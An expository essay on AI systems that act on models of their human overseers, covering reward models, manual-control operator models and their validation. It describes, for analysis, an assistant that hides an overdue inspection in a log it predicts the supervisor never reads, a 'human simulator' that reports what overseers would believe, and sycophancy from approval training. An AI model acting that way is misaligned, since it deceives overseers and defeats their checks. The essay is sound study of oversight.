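# Risks from AI systems that act on models of their human overseers

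## What a model of a human overseer is and how an AI uses it

A human model is any part of an AI system that represents or predicts a person's goals, beliefs, abilities or reactions. Any AI system that helps a person, or answers to one, acts on such a model. A navigation program that offers a faster route relies on the driver wanting to save time, and a robot that passes someone a cup relies on that person reaching for it. A human model can be as small as one assumed number or as large as most of a neural network. Models of overseers, the people who can approve, correct or stop a system, matter most for safety because an overseer is often the last check on the system's other mistakes.

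Two research traditions study these models. Engineers have built them since the Second World War to predict how a machine will perform together with its operator, the person who runs or supervises it. The National Academies' *Quantitative Modeling of Human Performance*, a survey of that work, separates output models, which only have to predict a person's response to a situation, from process models, which also describe how the person arrives at that response. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, came to these models later. Their systems learn what to do from human behavior and judgments, so the learning process includes some model of the human.

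### Explicit and implicit models

An explicit human model is one that designers wrote down, as an equation, a rule or an assumed reaction time. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX airliner contained one: the assumption, which the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets against the different responses of real crews, that a pilot would take "immediate action" against abnormal control forces. (The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

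An implicit human model is one that a system learned in training and nobody wrote down. For example, a chatbot may answer "did I do something wrong?" as if the user wanted reassurance. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) traces some flattering replies to this unstated guess. "Guess" here is shorthand for a regularity in the system's computations.

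People can read an explicit model and dispute it before the system runs, but they have to reconstruct an implicit one from the system's behavior or internal activity. A learned model can, however, pick up regularities that no engineer thought of. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, do not object to learned models as such, but worry that a learned model does not show its builders which aspects of human behavior the outcome depends on, and that until someone has researched this, nobody knows whether the model is good enough.

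Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, an early paper on software that adapts to its users, distinguished explicit from implicit models slightly differently. Rich also called a model explicit when users described themselves, and implicit when the system inferred it from their behavior. Rich preferred the second kind because people are poor sources of information about themselves and dislike answering questionnaires. But most of an implicit model consists of guesses, so the system needs to record how likely each one is to be right.

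### The five parts of a human model

A full model of a person would cover what they want, what they see and believe, how reliably they act on those wants and beliefs, how they respond to the machine, and how they differ from other people. Designers can get any one of these wrong and the rest right.

Rich gives an example of inferring what a person wants. A customer asks a ticket clerk the fare to New York and then asks when the next plane leaves. The clerk replies that the next plane is full but that there is room on the one at 8:04. The literal answer, 6:53, would have been true but useless. The typical error is to mistake a person's words for their goal. A correct inference can also become outdated. The same customer may come back the next day to meet someone arriving from New York, and a departure time would then be the wrong kind of answer.

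A model of a human overseer can easily leave out what the person sees and believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and gave it good ratings. Those ratings reflected what the viewers believed had happened, so it would be a mistake to read them as judgments of what actually happened. In Lang and Forré's formula, a person attaches a weight to each feature of a behavior. The behavior's real value is the sum, over all features, of each feature's weight times its actual strength. The person's feedback is the same sum with *believed* strength in place of actual strength. If "ball grasped" has weight 1, the misplaced hand has a real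 value of 0 but earns feedback of 1.

A model of an overseer also has to allow for mistakes, since nobody picks the best option every time. The usual approach is to treat people as Boltzmann-rational, which means they choose each option with probability proportional to exp(beta × value). If one of two options is better by one unit, a person picks it 50% of the time when beta is 0, 73% when beta is 1, and 95% when beta is 3. No beta of zero or more makes the worse option the more likely choice, but people do sometimes prefer the worse option. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), an autonomous car waiting to turn left had to predict whether a human driver would try to make a traffic light. When the light rarely turned red, accelerating was the better option, yet drivers preferred to stop. A Boltzmann-rational model did not predict this, but a model that also allowed for people's attitudes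 to risk did. The first model's failure is an example of misspecification, a mismatch between the form of a model and the process it describes, which more data of the same kind does not remove.

People also adjust to the machine they are working with. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents for a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooking as a team. Agents that had practised with copies of themselves did very well with those copies. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed for that partner, because they played as if their partner would respond the way they would. A study with real people showed the same pattern more weakly.

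The last topic is differences between people, which Rich illustrates with text editors. Research on expert users suggested minimizing keystrokes, while research on beginners suggested full English-like command words. An editor designed for one typical user therefore won't suit everyone.

Some recent designs represent several of these parts as separate terms. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a robot that models each person as acting from habit with some probability, following a Boltzmann rule the rest of the time, and holding possibly incorrect beliefs about other people's behavior.

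The parts of the model are hard to tell apart in practice, even when it has separate terms for them, because different causes can produce the same behavior. An overseer who lets a machine continue may like what it is doing, may not have noticed, may have pressed the wrong button, or may have learned that the machine usually corrects itself. So an error in one part tends to cause a false conclusion about another, as with the robot hand, where a mistake about what people could see led to a mistake about what they liked.

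Which parts of the model need the most care depends on the task, though. Markkula and Dogar compare two kitchen robots. One made tea with a person, and its success depended on how quickly the person understood its movements, so a model of human limbs would have added nothing. The limb model was essential for the other robot, which handed over dishes from a rack.

### Three uses

An AI system can use a human model to infer a person's goals. The model gives the probability of an action for each goal the person might have, and the system uses these probabilities to infer the goal from the action. Suppose a person reaches left, and the model predicts that people who want tea do this 90% of the time and people who want coffee do it 20% of the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the system calculates an 82% chance that the person wants tea. If people who want coffee actually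 reach left 60% of the time, the correct figure is 60%, and the system is overconfident only because its model is wrong. Alignment researchers use the term "reward inference" for the general task of working out what a person values from what the person does or says.

An AI can also run the same model forwards to predict how people will react. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes a car with a learned model of human drivers. In the model, each driver approximately maximizes a weighted sum of features such as the distance to lane boundaries and other cars. The car's planner predicts how a driver would respond to each possible move and uses those predictions to choose one. For example, the car can edge into a lane because the model predicts that the driver there will slow down. Sadigh reports that the resulting driving is more assertive and more efficient,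 and in many settings safer. But the car is now using its predictions to influence people, and the calculation it uses is not specific to drivers.

The remaining use is to produce what people will approve, and explaining it requires two terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A reward is a number that scores how well things are going. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and after many trials the thermostat might learn the policy of heating below 70°F and switching off above it.

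No one can write such a formula for a good essay or a clean table, so developers ask people instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. One neural network learned to assign rewards that accounted for those choices. Another, the policy, learned to maximize the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Lambert describes three steps for language models. Developers train a model to follow instructions, fit a predictor, called the reward model, to human preferences between answers, and then adjust the language model to score well on that predictor. This process is called training from human feedback, and the people whose judgments go into the reward model are called raters.

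A reward model is therefore itself a model of the human raters. In the 2017 system, part of this model was explicit. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the probability of preferring a clip follows the Boltzmann rule, with the clip's total reward as its value. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they slip even when one clip is plainly better, so the predicted probability of choosing either clip never exceeds 95%. Everything else was implicit in the network's weights. The equation accounts for what raters like and how often they slip, but not for what they failed to see, so a rater's false belief goes into the reward as if it were a preference.

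### Harm from error and harm from accuracy

Suppose an AI assistant runs maintenance at a chemical plant, where a shift supervisor approves its plans and watches the alarms. Its designers gave it the right goal, and it chooses the actions it expects to keep the plant safe. But its model of the supervisor predicts a response to any warning within a minute. One evening the assistant starts a pump while a valve is still open and posts a warning, expecting the supervisor to close the valve in time. The supervisor is on the phone, and a tank overflows. With a better estimate of how long supervisors take to respond, the assistant would have waited.

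In another version of the plant example, the supervisor is the same, but the assistant selects whatever the supervisor will approve, and its model of the supervisor is excellent. It correctly predicts that the supervisor reads the one-page summary, hates shutdowns and never opens the inspection log. The plan with the highest predicted approval postpones an overdue inspection and mentions this only in the log, and the supervisor signs it. A cruder model would have been safer, because an assistant that could not predict that the supervisor skips the log would sometimes have put the postponement in the summary.

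Improving an AI's model of its human overseers prevents harm caused by errors in the model but worsens harm caused by its accuracy. Preventing the second kind of harm requires giving the AI a different aim, or using a check whose result it cannot predict and cater to.

The more familiar kind of harm comes from errors in an AI's model of people. Markkula and Dogar note that a self-driving car will not drive defensively enough if its model assumes that other drivers never brake late or hard. Language models may have a similar problem. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training on approval leads a model to treat a human challenge as evidence that its answer was wrong, so it gives way even when the operator is mistaken. That explanation fits the observed behavior, but the study had no access to the models' internals.

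The case that accurate models of overseers can cause harm rests more on argument. *Thoughts on Human Models* imagines an AI that designs a city's transit system, and people who inspect the design before it is built. If the AI has no model of human approval, a design that looks good to the inspectors is decent evidence of a good design. If it has one, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to the inspectors, much as a high test score is weaker evidence of a student's knowledge if the student has studied only past tests. The essay adds that knowledge of people's blind spots is also needed to manipulate them, which means influencing them by exploiting weaknesses in their judgment instead of giving them good reasons.

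*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond. People judge its plans by predicted camera footage, which could look fine even with the diamond gone if someone had tampered with the camera. Developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the room, using situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. One possible reporter, the direct translator, reports what the AI's own predictions imply about the diamond. Another, the human simulator, reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give the same answers to the training questions and differ only when the footage is misleading. If the human answers used in training contain mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

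Whether an accurate model of overseers is harmful depends on what it is accurate about. Lang and Forré want a more accurate model of evaluators so that an AI can interpret their feedback correctly. If viewers praise a robot because they mistakenly believe it is gripping a ball, a system that models this belief can credit the praise to grasping and stop rewarding the near miss. *Thoughts on Human Models* also concedes that useful AI can hardly avoid modeling humans, since even a transit system has to serve people. A reward model, however, can predict raters' choices almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they want, and testing it on more of their choices will not reveal the error. For the same reason, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) accepts approval as part of an oversight system only if someone audits that approval against independent measures of oversight quality.

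## Engineering models of human operators and how operators adapt

Pilots change how they fly to suit the aircraft, but they do so in a regular way, so an engineer who knows the aircraft can often predict the change. McRuer and Krendel (1974) describe this finding in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*. In 1930, before engineers had found this regularity, pilots' adaptation looked like a reason not to model them at all. W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan warned that year, in a report for the British Aeronautical Research Committee, that a pilot who handled one machine according to certain laws might apply different ones to the next, and that the possible laws were too numerous for a general analysis. McRuer and Krendel quote this warning and add that the problem is even harder because many things besides the aircraft affect a pilot.

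### Why engineers wrote equations for people

The Second World War pushed engineers to model human operators. New weapons worked only with a human operator, and their designers needed numbers to describe how that operator behaved. In England, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin studied how gunners moved a power-driven gun in response to their aiming error. He hoped the relationship would be roughly linear (twice the error, twice the correction), because engineers already had a good theory of automatic devices that work this way. *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction* (Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna, 2022) describes the resulting approach as treating the person as an inanimate feedback controller, meaning a device that keeps correcting the difference between where something is and where it should be. The controller's input is what the person sees, and its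 output is a hand movement.

A designer can use such a model to calculate whether the pilot and aircraft will be stable together, and how much error will remain, before anyone flies the aircraft. Designers had previously relied mostly on trial and error, some of it in test flights.

Most of the data come from one laboratory task. A person moves a stick to keep a dot on a fixed mark on a screen, and the dot shows only the current error. The target moves seemingly at random, so the person cannot learn the pattern and has to react. The stick controls the dot through a simulated machine, which the experimenter can change.

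### The crossover model

McRuer and Krendel show recordings of a professional instructor pilot doing this task with several machines. When the stick set the speed of the output, the pilot's movements were almost a scaled copy of the error 0.14 seconds earlier. When the stick set the output's acceleration, they looked nothing like the error. The pilot was now responding to how fast the error was changing. But if one multiplies the pilot's behavior by the machine's, the result has nearly the same form in both cases:

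human × machine ≈ ωc · e^(−τs) / s

This is the crossover model. In control engineers' notation, dividing by s means adding a signal up over time, and multiplying by s means taking its rate of change. So K/s stands for a machine whose stick sets the output's speed, and K/s² for one whose stick sets the output's acceleration, where K is the machine's sensitivity. The 1/s in the formula means that person and machine together move the output at a speed proportional to the error. The term e^(−τs) is a delay of τ seconds, the time the person takes to see, process and move their muscles. The crossover frequency ωc, in radians per second, measures how hard the person corrects. Person and machine closely follow target movements much slower than ωc and hardly respond to much faster ones.

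Dividing the formula by the machine's transfer function gives the human's. For K/s, the result is (ωc/K) · e^(−τs), which means the person multiplies the error by a constant, after a delay. For K/s², it is (ωc/K) · s · e^(−τs), so the person has to respond to the error's rate of change, in effect anticipating where the error is heading.

| Machine | What the stick sets | What the person does | Delay in the recordings |
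| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | position | adds up the error over time | 0.18 s (a different, less trained person) |
| K/s | speed | multiplies the error | 0.14 s |
| K/s² | acceleration | responds to the error's rate of change | 0.43 s |
| K/(s − 2) | speed, but the output also runs away by itself | multiplies the error | 0.07 s |

Steering a car at moderate speed is roughly a K/s task, and turning a spacecraft with its stabilizing damper off is roughly K/s². The last column shows that a person's delay is not fixed. Anticipation lengthens it, and the same pilot was twice as fast with an unstable machine as with a stable one.

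Suppose ωc is 4 rad/s, which is one cycle every 1.6 seconds, and τ is 0.2 s. At the crossover frequency, each correction is as large as the error that prompted it, so a correction that arrives half a cycle (180°) late pushes the wrong way and keeps the oscillation going. The phase margin is how far the total lag falls short of 180°. The 1/s term adds 90° of lag, and the delay adds 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 radians, or 45.8°. The phase margin is therefore 180° − 90° − 45.8° = 44.2°, and errors die out.

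Then the machine changes to K/s², while the person still acts as a plain gain and ωc stays the same. The two integrations contribute 180° of phase lag and the delay adds 45.8°, so the margin is −45.8°. Each correction now makes the next error larger. Correcting more gently lowers ωc and reduces the lag from the delay, but never brings the margin above zero. The loop remains unstable until the person starts responding to the error's rate of change, which adds 90° to the margin.

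Operators who adapt don't recover all of their old phase margin. In measurements that McRuer and Krendel reproduce, ωc was about 4.75 rad/s and τ about 0.18 s for K/s, compared with 3.25 rad/s and 0.33 s for K/s². The formula above gives margins of about 41° for K/s and 29° for K/s², so people were closer to instability on the more difficult machine even though they corrected less aggressively.

The model also predicts how much error will remain. If the target's movements are spread evenly over frequencies up to ωi, and ωi is well below ωc, the mean squared error is about one third of (ωi/ωc)² times the target's mean squared movement. If ωi is 1 rad/s and ωc is 4 rad/s, the mean squared error is 2.1% of the target's mean squared movement, so the typical error is about 14% of the typical target movement. Making the stick more sensitive doesn't reduce the error for long, because people offset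 the change by moving the stick less, and ωc returns to where it was.

The formula is accurate only around the crossover frequency, which is usually enough to predict stability. It never explains everything the person does, and engineers treat the unexplained part, called the remnant, as noise. The operators tested were highly motivated, well-trained men who gave the task their full attention in comfortable conditions, and McRuer and Krendel regard the results as the best performance to expect from a pilot.

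The crossover model meets Crowley and Skan's objection by describing the pilot and machine together, because their combined behavior stays the same while the pilot's own behavior changes from one machine to the next. Someone who had tested the instructor pilot only on the K/s machine would have written down "plain gain, 0.14 seconds", an accurate description for that machine that would have been wrong for the next.

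### The optimal control model

The crossover model needs a set of adjustment rules to describe how people adapt to each machine, and it becomes awkward with several displays and controls. In the late 1960s, a group at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman instead tried calculating what the best possible operator with human limitations would do. Baron's *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control Model* states the basic assumption that a well-motivated, well-trained operator acts nearly optimally, subject to the operator's own limitations and understanding of the task.

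The analyst first describes the machine, the disturbances (such as gusts), what the displays show, and a criterion to minimize, typically a mix of tracking error and control effort. The model then works through these steps:

1. The operator observes each displayed quantity with some random error. The error is larger for displays that get less attention.
2. A delay makes the observations slightly out of date.
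3. An estimator combines the observations with the operator's expectations, and a predictor brings the result up to date. Both rely on an internal model, which stands for the operator's knowledge of how the machine behaves and what disturbs it.
4. A control rule turns the estimate into the action that best serves the criterion.
5. Motor noise makes the action imprecise, and a filter smooths it, since people cannot or will not move the controls arbitrarily fast.

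To illustrate the third step, suppose a pilot expects to be 10 meters above the glide path and the instrument seems to show 14. If the observation's variance is three times that of the expectation, the best estimate moves a quarter of the way, to 11. A pilot who only glimpsed the instrument would have a noisier observation and should adjust the estimate less. The reading is also 0.2 seconds old. If the aircraft is rising away from the path at 5 meters per second, it has risen another meter since then, so the best estimate for the present is 12 meters.

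Unlike the crossover model, this one needs no separate rule for each machine, because the optimization produces the adaptation. Baron reports that it matched operators on K, K/s and K/s² machines with nearly the same noise and delay values throughout. For a hovering aircraft, most predictions of how stability changes would affect performance fell within one standard deviation of the simulator data. The best evidence is probably Kleinman and Killingsworth's study of landings on a short touchdown area, because they made their predictions first and compared them with test data afterwards. The agreement was very good. However, Baron helped develop the model, and much of the work in the overview comes from the same group.

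Baron also names two weaknesses in the model. An operator may be optimizing something other than the criterion the analyst chose. The model also assumes that the operator has a perfect internal model of the machine, which works for trained people but causes problems with beginners. This assumption should cause the same problems with an expert whose machine has just changed.

Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) are harsher in *Manual Control Cybernetics*, arguing that optimal control models have too many parameters for experiments to validate. The models' good predictions do not refute this, because several combinations of noise, delay and criterion may produce much the same stick movements. A good match therefore does not show that the analyst found the right combination. A designer choosing between two displays can tolerate this ambiguity, but it is a more serious problem for anyone who wants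 to infer from the model what the operator was trying to achieve.

### Operators whose machine changes

Both models describe people who have finished adapting, and neither predicts when an operator will notice a change or how long the adjustment will take. Mulder and colleagues consider this a basic limitation of the field. The usual methods need long measurements of fully trained people under steady conditions, which average out any adaptation. Yet the ability to adapt is often the only reason to keep a human in the loop. Mulder and colleagues distinguish learning, in which a novice slowly masters a fixed task, from adaptation, in which a proficient operator switches strategy because the task has changed. They suggest that adaptation begins when the machine's response does not match what the operator expected.

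A Delft University of Technology study, *Using the Hess Adaptive Pilot Model for Modeling Human Operator's Control Adaptations* (Jakimovska, Pool and colleagues, 2023), compared the engineer Ronald Hess's model of this switch with data from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, ten people who were new to tracking tasks practiced and then tracked a moving target while the machine's dynamics changed abruptly from approximately K/s to approximately K/s², or the reverse.

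Hess's model compares how fast the output is moving with how fast it should be moving, given the current error. When the smoothed mismatch exceeds three times its usual level, the simulated operator changes two gains, one for the error and one for the output's speed. The size of the change depends on the mismatch.

To make the model fit, the researchers had to add a human delay of 0.2 seconds, set the gains separately for each person, and let one gain fall while the other rose, which the original model did not allow. For steady tracking, the altered model accounted for an average of 63% of the variance in people's stick movements on the K/s machine and 50% on the harder K/s² machine. Three people's data on the K/s² machine were too inconsistent to fit, which left seven people for the main test.

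When the machine became harder to control, Hess's original settings set off the trigger for only one of the seven people. A more sensitive setting worked for five, but nothing worked for the other two. Those two had the lowest crossover frequencies in the group, at 0.75 rad/s, and the authors conclude that the adaptive logic fails for people below about 0.9 rad/s. The two corrected gently and already had the largest errors before the change, so the additional error probably stood out less.

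Even the five successes depended on the test conditions. With a second target signal, made of the same frequencies in a different arrangement, the trigger worked for only two people. In simulations that varied the moment of the change 1,000 times, the trigger responded in 53% of cases with one signal and 74% with the other, mostly when the target was moving quickly.

Where the trigger did respond, the adjusted gains were realistic, and the researchers report a 30% better fit after the change than for a model that never adapts. But they had set the strength of the adjustment separately for each person so that the gains would end up near the values expected for the harder machine. The results are therefore evidence that the model can detect the change in some people, but not that it can predict how much they will adapt. In the first seconds after the change, the real operators also adjusted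 faster than the model, which tracked much worse than the operators even when the researchers let its gains jump instantly.

When the machine became easier to control, the trigger in Hess's model did not activate for anyone. The trigger depends only on growing error, and the error does not grow because the old strategy still works on an easier machine. Missing the change mattered little in this case, since a model with unchanged gains still described people's behavior fairly well. It could matter more elsewhere, because a detector that relies on errors will miss any change in a person's behavior that does not immediately cause an error.

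So a model fitted to a person using one machine may not hold when the machine changes. The same is probably true when an AI's policy changes, although the tracking experiments varied a machine's dynamics, not an AI's policy. Suppose engineers measure how quickly a plant supervisor responds to an AI assistant that posts two warnings per shift, and use the result as the assistant's model of the supervisor. If the assistant posts forty warnings per shift after an update, the supervisor may start skimming them, and the measured response time would no longer be accurate. If the update instead makes the assistant more reliable, the supervisor may gradually stop checking. As with the change to an easier machine, nothing goes wrong at first, so there is no sign that the supervisor has changed.

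An AI that plans with a model of human behavior can make that model inaccurate by changing its own policy. It searches for the policy that works best according to the model, and that policy may be quite unlike the one people were responding to when engineers collected the data. More data from the old policy would not help, so engineers would have to measure people again under the new one, and more than once if people keep adjusting.

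### What carries over to judgment and supervision

Scibilia and colleagues use a division by Jens Rasmussen, who studied human error in complex systems, of behavior into skill-based (continuous control), rule-based (discrete decisions that follow a stored rule) and knowledge-based (dealing with unexpected events or unfamiliar surroundings). Traditional control models mainly describe skill-based behavior, such as keeping a dot on a mark, but most oversight of AI, such as approving an AI's plan, is rule-based or knowledge-based.

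The first half of the optimal control model carries over best. It covers what a person sees, with how much noise and delay, and what they conclude from it. Researchers can keep that half and replace the control rule with a decision rule. Levison and Tanner did this for people judging whether a noisy signal was within tolerance, and the predictions compared well with the data. Gai and Curry predicted how long people would take to notice a failure, first in a simple laboratory task and then while monitoring a simulated automatic landing. Baron reports good agreement in both. An overseer watching an AI does something similar, but usually without an instrument that displays the relevant quantity.

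Models of operators who supervise have less evidence behind them than models of operators who watch. Muralidharan and Baron modeled an operator in charge of several remotely piloted vehicles, who makes occasional decisions and rarely takes direct control. Nobody had tested that model against people when Baron wrote the overview. Other engineers replaced control equations for such work with representations of the operator's tasks and goals. One example is OFMspert, a program that infers what a control-room operator is trying to do.

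McRuer and Krendel's way of recording conditions also carries over. They sort the influences on an operator into the task, the environment, the procedure (such as instructions and training) and the operator's state (such as fatigue and motivation). An assumed reaction time means little without this information. A supervisor who responds within a minute when rested and expecting an alarm may take longer at the end of a night shift.

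The equations themselves do not carry over. The crossover model applies only when a person can continuously see and correct an error, which someone who approves a plan once cannot do. The model is a special case even within manual control. Mulder and colleagues write that their field can model "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule". Drivers, for example, can see the road ahead. In tracking experiments with such a preview, people responded mainly to a point between about 0.6 and 2 seconds ahead, and the field still has no generally accepted model of how people use the preview.

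Specifying the criterion is another obstacle. In a tracking experiment, the researcher tells people what to aim for, so the analyst can write that goal into the model. But an AI often has to find out what its overseer wants.

Finally, the assumption that operators behave near-optimally seems to depend on how quickly mistakes have consequences. McRuer and Krendel note that a pilot's behavior varied a good deal from run to run at low frequencies, where this hardly affected performance, much less around the crossover frequency, and almost not at all when the machine was badly unstable. Baron describes an experiment in which people controlled four systems at once, and the model predicted their total scores better than their scores on each system. Baron's explanation is that different ways of dividing attention gave nearly the same total, so people had no reason to look for the best one and kept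 their personal habits. An overseer who approves a flawed plan may not find out for months, if ever, so there is much less reason to expect near-optimal behavior from an overseer than from a pilot controlling an unstable aircraft.

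## How models of people are tested against human data

Saying that a model of people agrees with the data can mean three things. The model may fit data that its builders already had. It may predict data that played no part in building it. Or it may predict people's actions correctly by reproducing the process that leads to them. People sometimes call a model "validated" for any of these reasons, but a model can pass one test and fail another, and fitting known data is by far the easiest.

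### Why a good fit can be weak evidence

Suppose a plant supervisor takes 40, 70, 55 and 90 seconds to answer an alarm on four successive shifts. A cubic formula has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through all four points. It then forecasts 270 seconds for the fifth shift. A straight line misses the data by up to 16 seconds and forecasts about 98 seconds. The cubic fits better, but it would have fitted any four response times exactly, so its fit is no reason to believe the 270-second forecast.

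Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that a close fit to the data is not by itself a reason to put more trust in a theory with adjustable numbers. A reader also needs to know what the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and how likely other outcomes were in the first place. The cubic fails the first test because it can fit any four response times. A stricter model might allow only response times that rise from shift to shift, but if the same supervisor's times vary by a minute from one alarm to the next, four rising times could easily be luck. A model that rules out only responses faster than a tenth of a second gains little support from a good fit, because nobody expected such responses.

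One way to judge a model's flexibility is to check where its parameter values come from. *Issues and Research Recommendations*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1990 survey of operator models, sorts parameters on this basis. Some describe the equipment, such as the distance between two controls. Others describe people but stay the same across the conditions of interest, such as the time it takes to reach for a switch. Some change with the conditions according to a known rule, as the crossover model's do. The rest are free parameters, whose values the modeler either assumes or adjusts afterwards until the model fits. The chapter recommends using as few free parameters as possible. It also asks developers to label every parameter by type, because outsiders often can't tell how many a model has or what they do.

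Correct predictions are better evidence for a model than a good fit to existing data, because nobody can adjust a model to data that do not exist yet. This is why the landing study in the previous section is somewhat convincing. But the strength of this evidence depends on how much the new data differ from the old. A model may predict how the same supervisors will respond next week and still fail with different supervisors, or with the same ones in the unusual situations that safety usually depends on, such as a night when three alarms sound at once.

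It is harder to establish that a model matches how a person makes decisions. Suppose a supervisor has approved every plan shorter than a page and sent back every longer one. One model could be that the supervisor reads each plan carefully and the long ones happened to contain mistakes, and another that the supervisor approves anything short. Both models fit every decision so far, and both may predict the next fifty. They make different predictions about a short plan with a serious mistake, which is the case a safety engineer cares about. An engineer could slip such a plan into the queue and see whether the supervisor approves it, or could try to find out why the supervisor approves plans.

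### How OFMspert inferred a controller's intentions

Researchers tested OFMspert, the control-room program mentioned in the previous section, using the second approach, which compares a model's account of people's reasons with another account of them. Christine Mitchell's group at Georgia Tech built OFMspert in the 1980s with NASA funding. They wanted a computer assistant to give reminders and advice suited to what the operator was doing at the moment. In *Operator Function Modeling*, Mitchell (1990) suggests that the model of the operator may be the most important design issue for such an assistant, since everything else depends on it.

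The group worked with a simulation of a NASA ground station for satellites in near-earth orbit. Each satellite is in contact with the station for about ten minutes, during which a chain of computers and recorders has to capture its data. An automatic scheduler assigns the equipment for up to five satellites at once. The human operator watches the data flow and deals with problems the scheduler cannot handle, such as equipment failures, requests for unscheduled contacts, and a schedule that may be twelve hours out of date. The operator also has to release any equipment they set up by hand, or no other satellite can use it.

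OFMspert represents this job as a hierarchy of goals, plans, tasks and actions. Each goal, such as controlling a current contact, has plans, such as replacing a failed component. Each plan has tasks, such as finding a replacement that nobody else has booked. Actions, at the bottom, are typed commands and requests for display pages. The program receives a record of the actions and of equipment events, and has to infer the goals, plans and tasks.

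OFMspert uses a shared data structure called a blackboard. When something happens in the equipment, the program posts the goals, plans and tasks that the event calls for. When the operator acts, the program looks up which types of task the action could serve and links the action to every task of those types on the blackboard.

*Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks* (Mitchell, 1989) gives a worked example in which two satellites, PM and GEO, begin sending data. For each, OFMspert posts the goal of controlling the contact, along with tasks for checking the data and the hardware. The operator opens the main telemetry page, which could serve the data check for either satellite, so OFMspert links the request to both. Then RUP2, a recorder that PM is using, fails, and OFMspert adds a plan to replace it. The plan's tasks include finding out how much longer PM needs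 a recorder and finding a free one.

The operator opens the same telemetry page again. This time OFMspert links the request to three tasks, because the page can also help the operator work out how long PM's contact will last. Next the operator opens the schedule of another recorder, RUP1, and the program infers that the operator is looking for a replacement. Finally the operator opens the schedule of NAS5, a different type of machine. Nothing of that type has failed, so OFMspert leaves the request on the blackboard unexplained.

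The program therefore interprets the same action differently when events have changed. It links an action to every task the action might serve, which makes it less likely to conclude that the operator has forgotten a check. But an inference that covers every likely purpose is difficult to prove wrong, which is a form of the flexibility that Roberts and Pashler warn about.

### Two yardsticks for the same program

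Patricia Jones, a student in the group, ran two experiments to test whether OFMspert's inferences were correct. OFMspert's interpretation of an action matched a human judge's when both interpreted the action as supporting the same tasks.

In the first experiment, an expert in the control system read logs of ten operators' last three sessions, which recorded every action, equipment failure and contact in progress. The expert wrote down the likely intention behind each action, and Jones compared the answers with OFMspert's.

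In the second experiment, the operators stated their own intentions. Two people each ran the simulation for seven sessions and explained aloud why they took each action. If they acted without giving a reason, the experimenter sometimes asked "Why?"

The table shows how often OFMspert agreed with each, in percent, as Mitchell reports it.

| Action | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with operators' reports |
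| --- | --- | --- |
| Configure equipment for a contact | 100 | 100 |
| View data at the ends of the chain | 100 | 76.5 |
| Release equipment | 97.1 | 100 |
| View the main telemetry page | 96.3 | 70.2 |
| Answer a request for a contact | 91.4 | 96.2 |
| Reconfigure after a schedule failure | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| View data inside the chain | 87.1 | 84.3 |
| Replace failed equipment | 75.3 | 94.8 |
| View a satellite's schedule | 66.7 | 85.7 |
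| View the whole station's schedule | 50.3 | 75.5 |
| View an equipment schedule | 21.8 | 90.3 |
| View the events page | 17.7 | 53.9 |
| View the page of pending requests | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Commands scored higher than most requests to look at something, as expected, because a command to configure equipment has one obvious purpose, while people look at a schedule for many reasons. The highest scores are therefore the least informative, because almost any sensible program would infer that someone who configures equipment for a contact wants to support that contact.

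The row for equipment schedules is the most striking. OFMspert seems to have misunderstood nearly four out of five of these requests if the expert is the judge, but fewer than one in ten if the operators are. A small sample does not explain the second figure, since the program matched 25 of one operator's 31 requests and all 31 of the other's.

One possible explanation is that the expert was wrong. Someone reading a log can see that an operator opened a schedule but has to guess why. If the operators in both experiments had similar habits and their own reports are accurate, the 21.8% mostly measures the expert's mistakes.

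Another possible explanation is that the operators behaved differently. The two experiments used different people, and the second group had to talk while they worked. Mitchell attributes many of the mismatches to OFMspert having no representation of planning ahead or browsing, so it could not correctly interpret someone who looked at a schedule to prepare for a later contact. The ten operators in the first experiment may have done this often, while the two in the second may have opened equipment schedules mainly when something had failed. If so, the expert was right, and the 21.8% measures a real gap in the model.

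The published rates don't show which explanation is right, because the judge and the operators changed at the same time. To tell the explanations apart, Jones would have needed the expert to interpret the same sessions in which the operators explained themselves. The difference matters because a designer who believed the first explanation would leave the program alone, while one who believed the second would add planning to the model.

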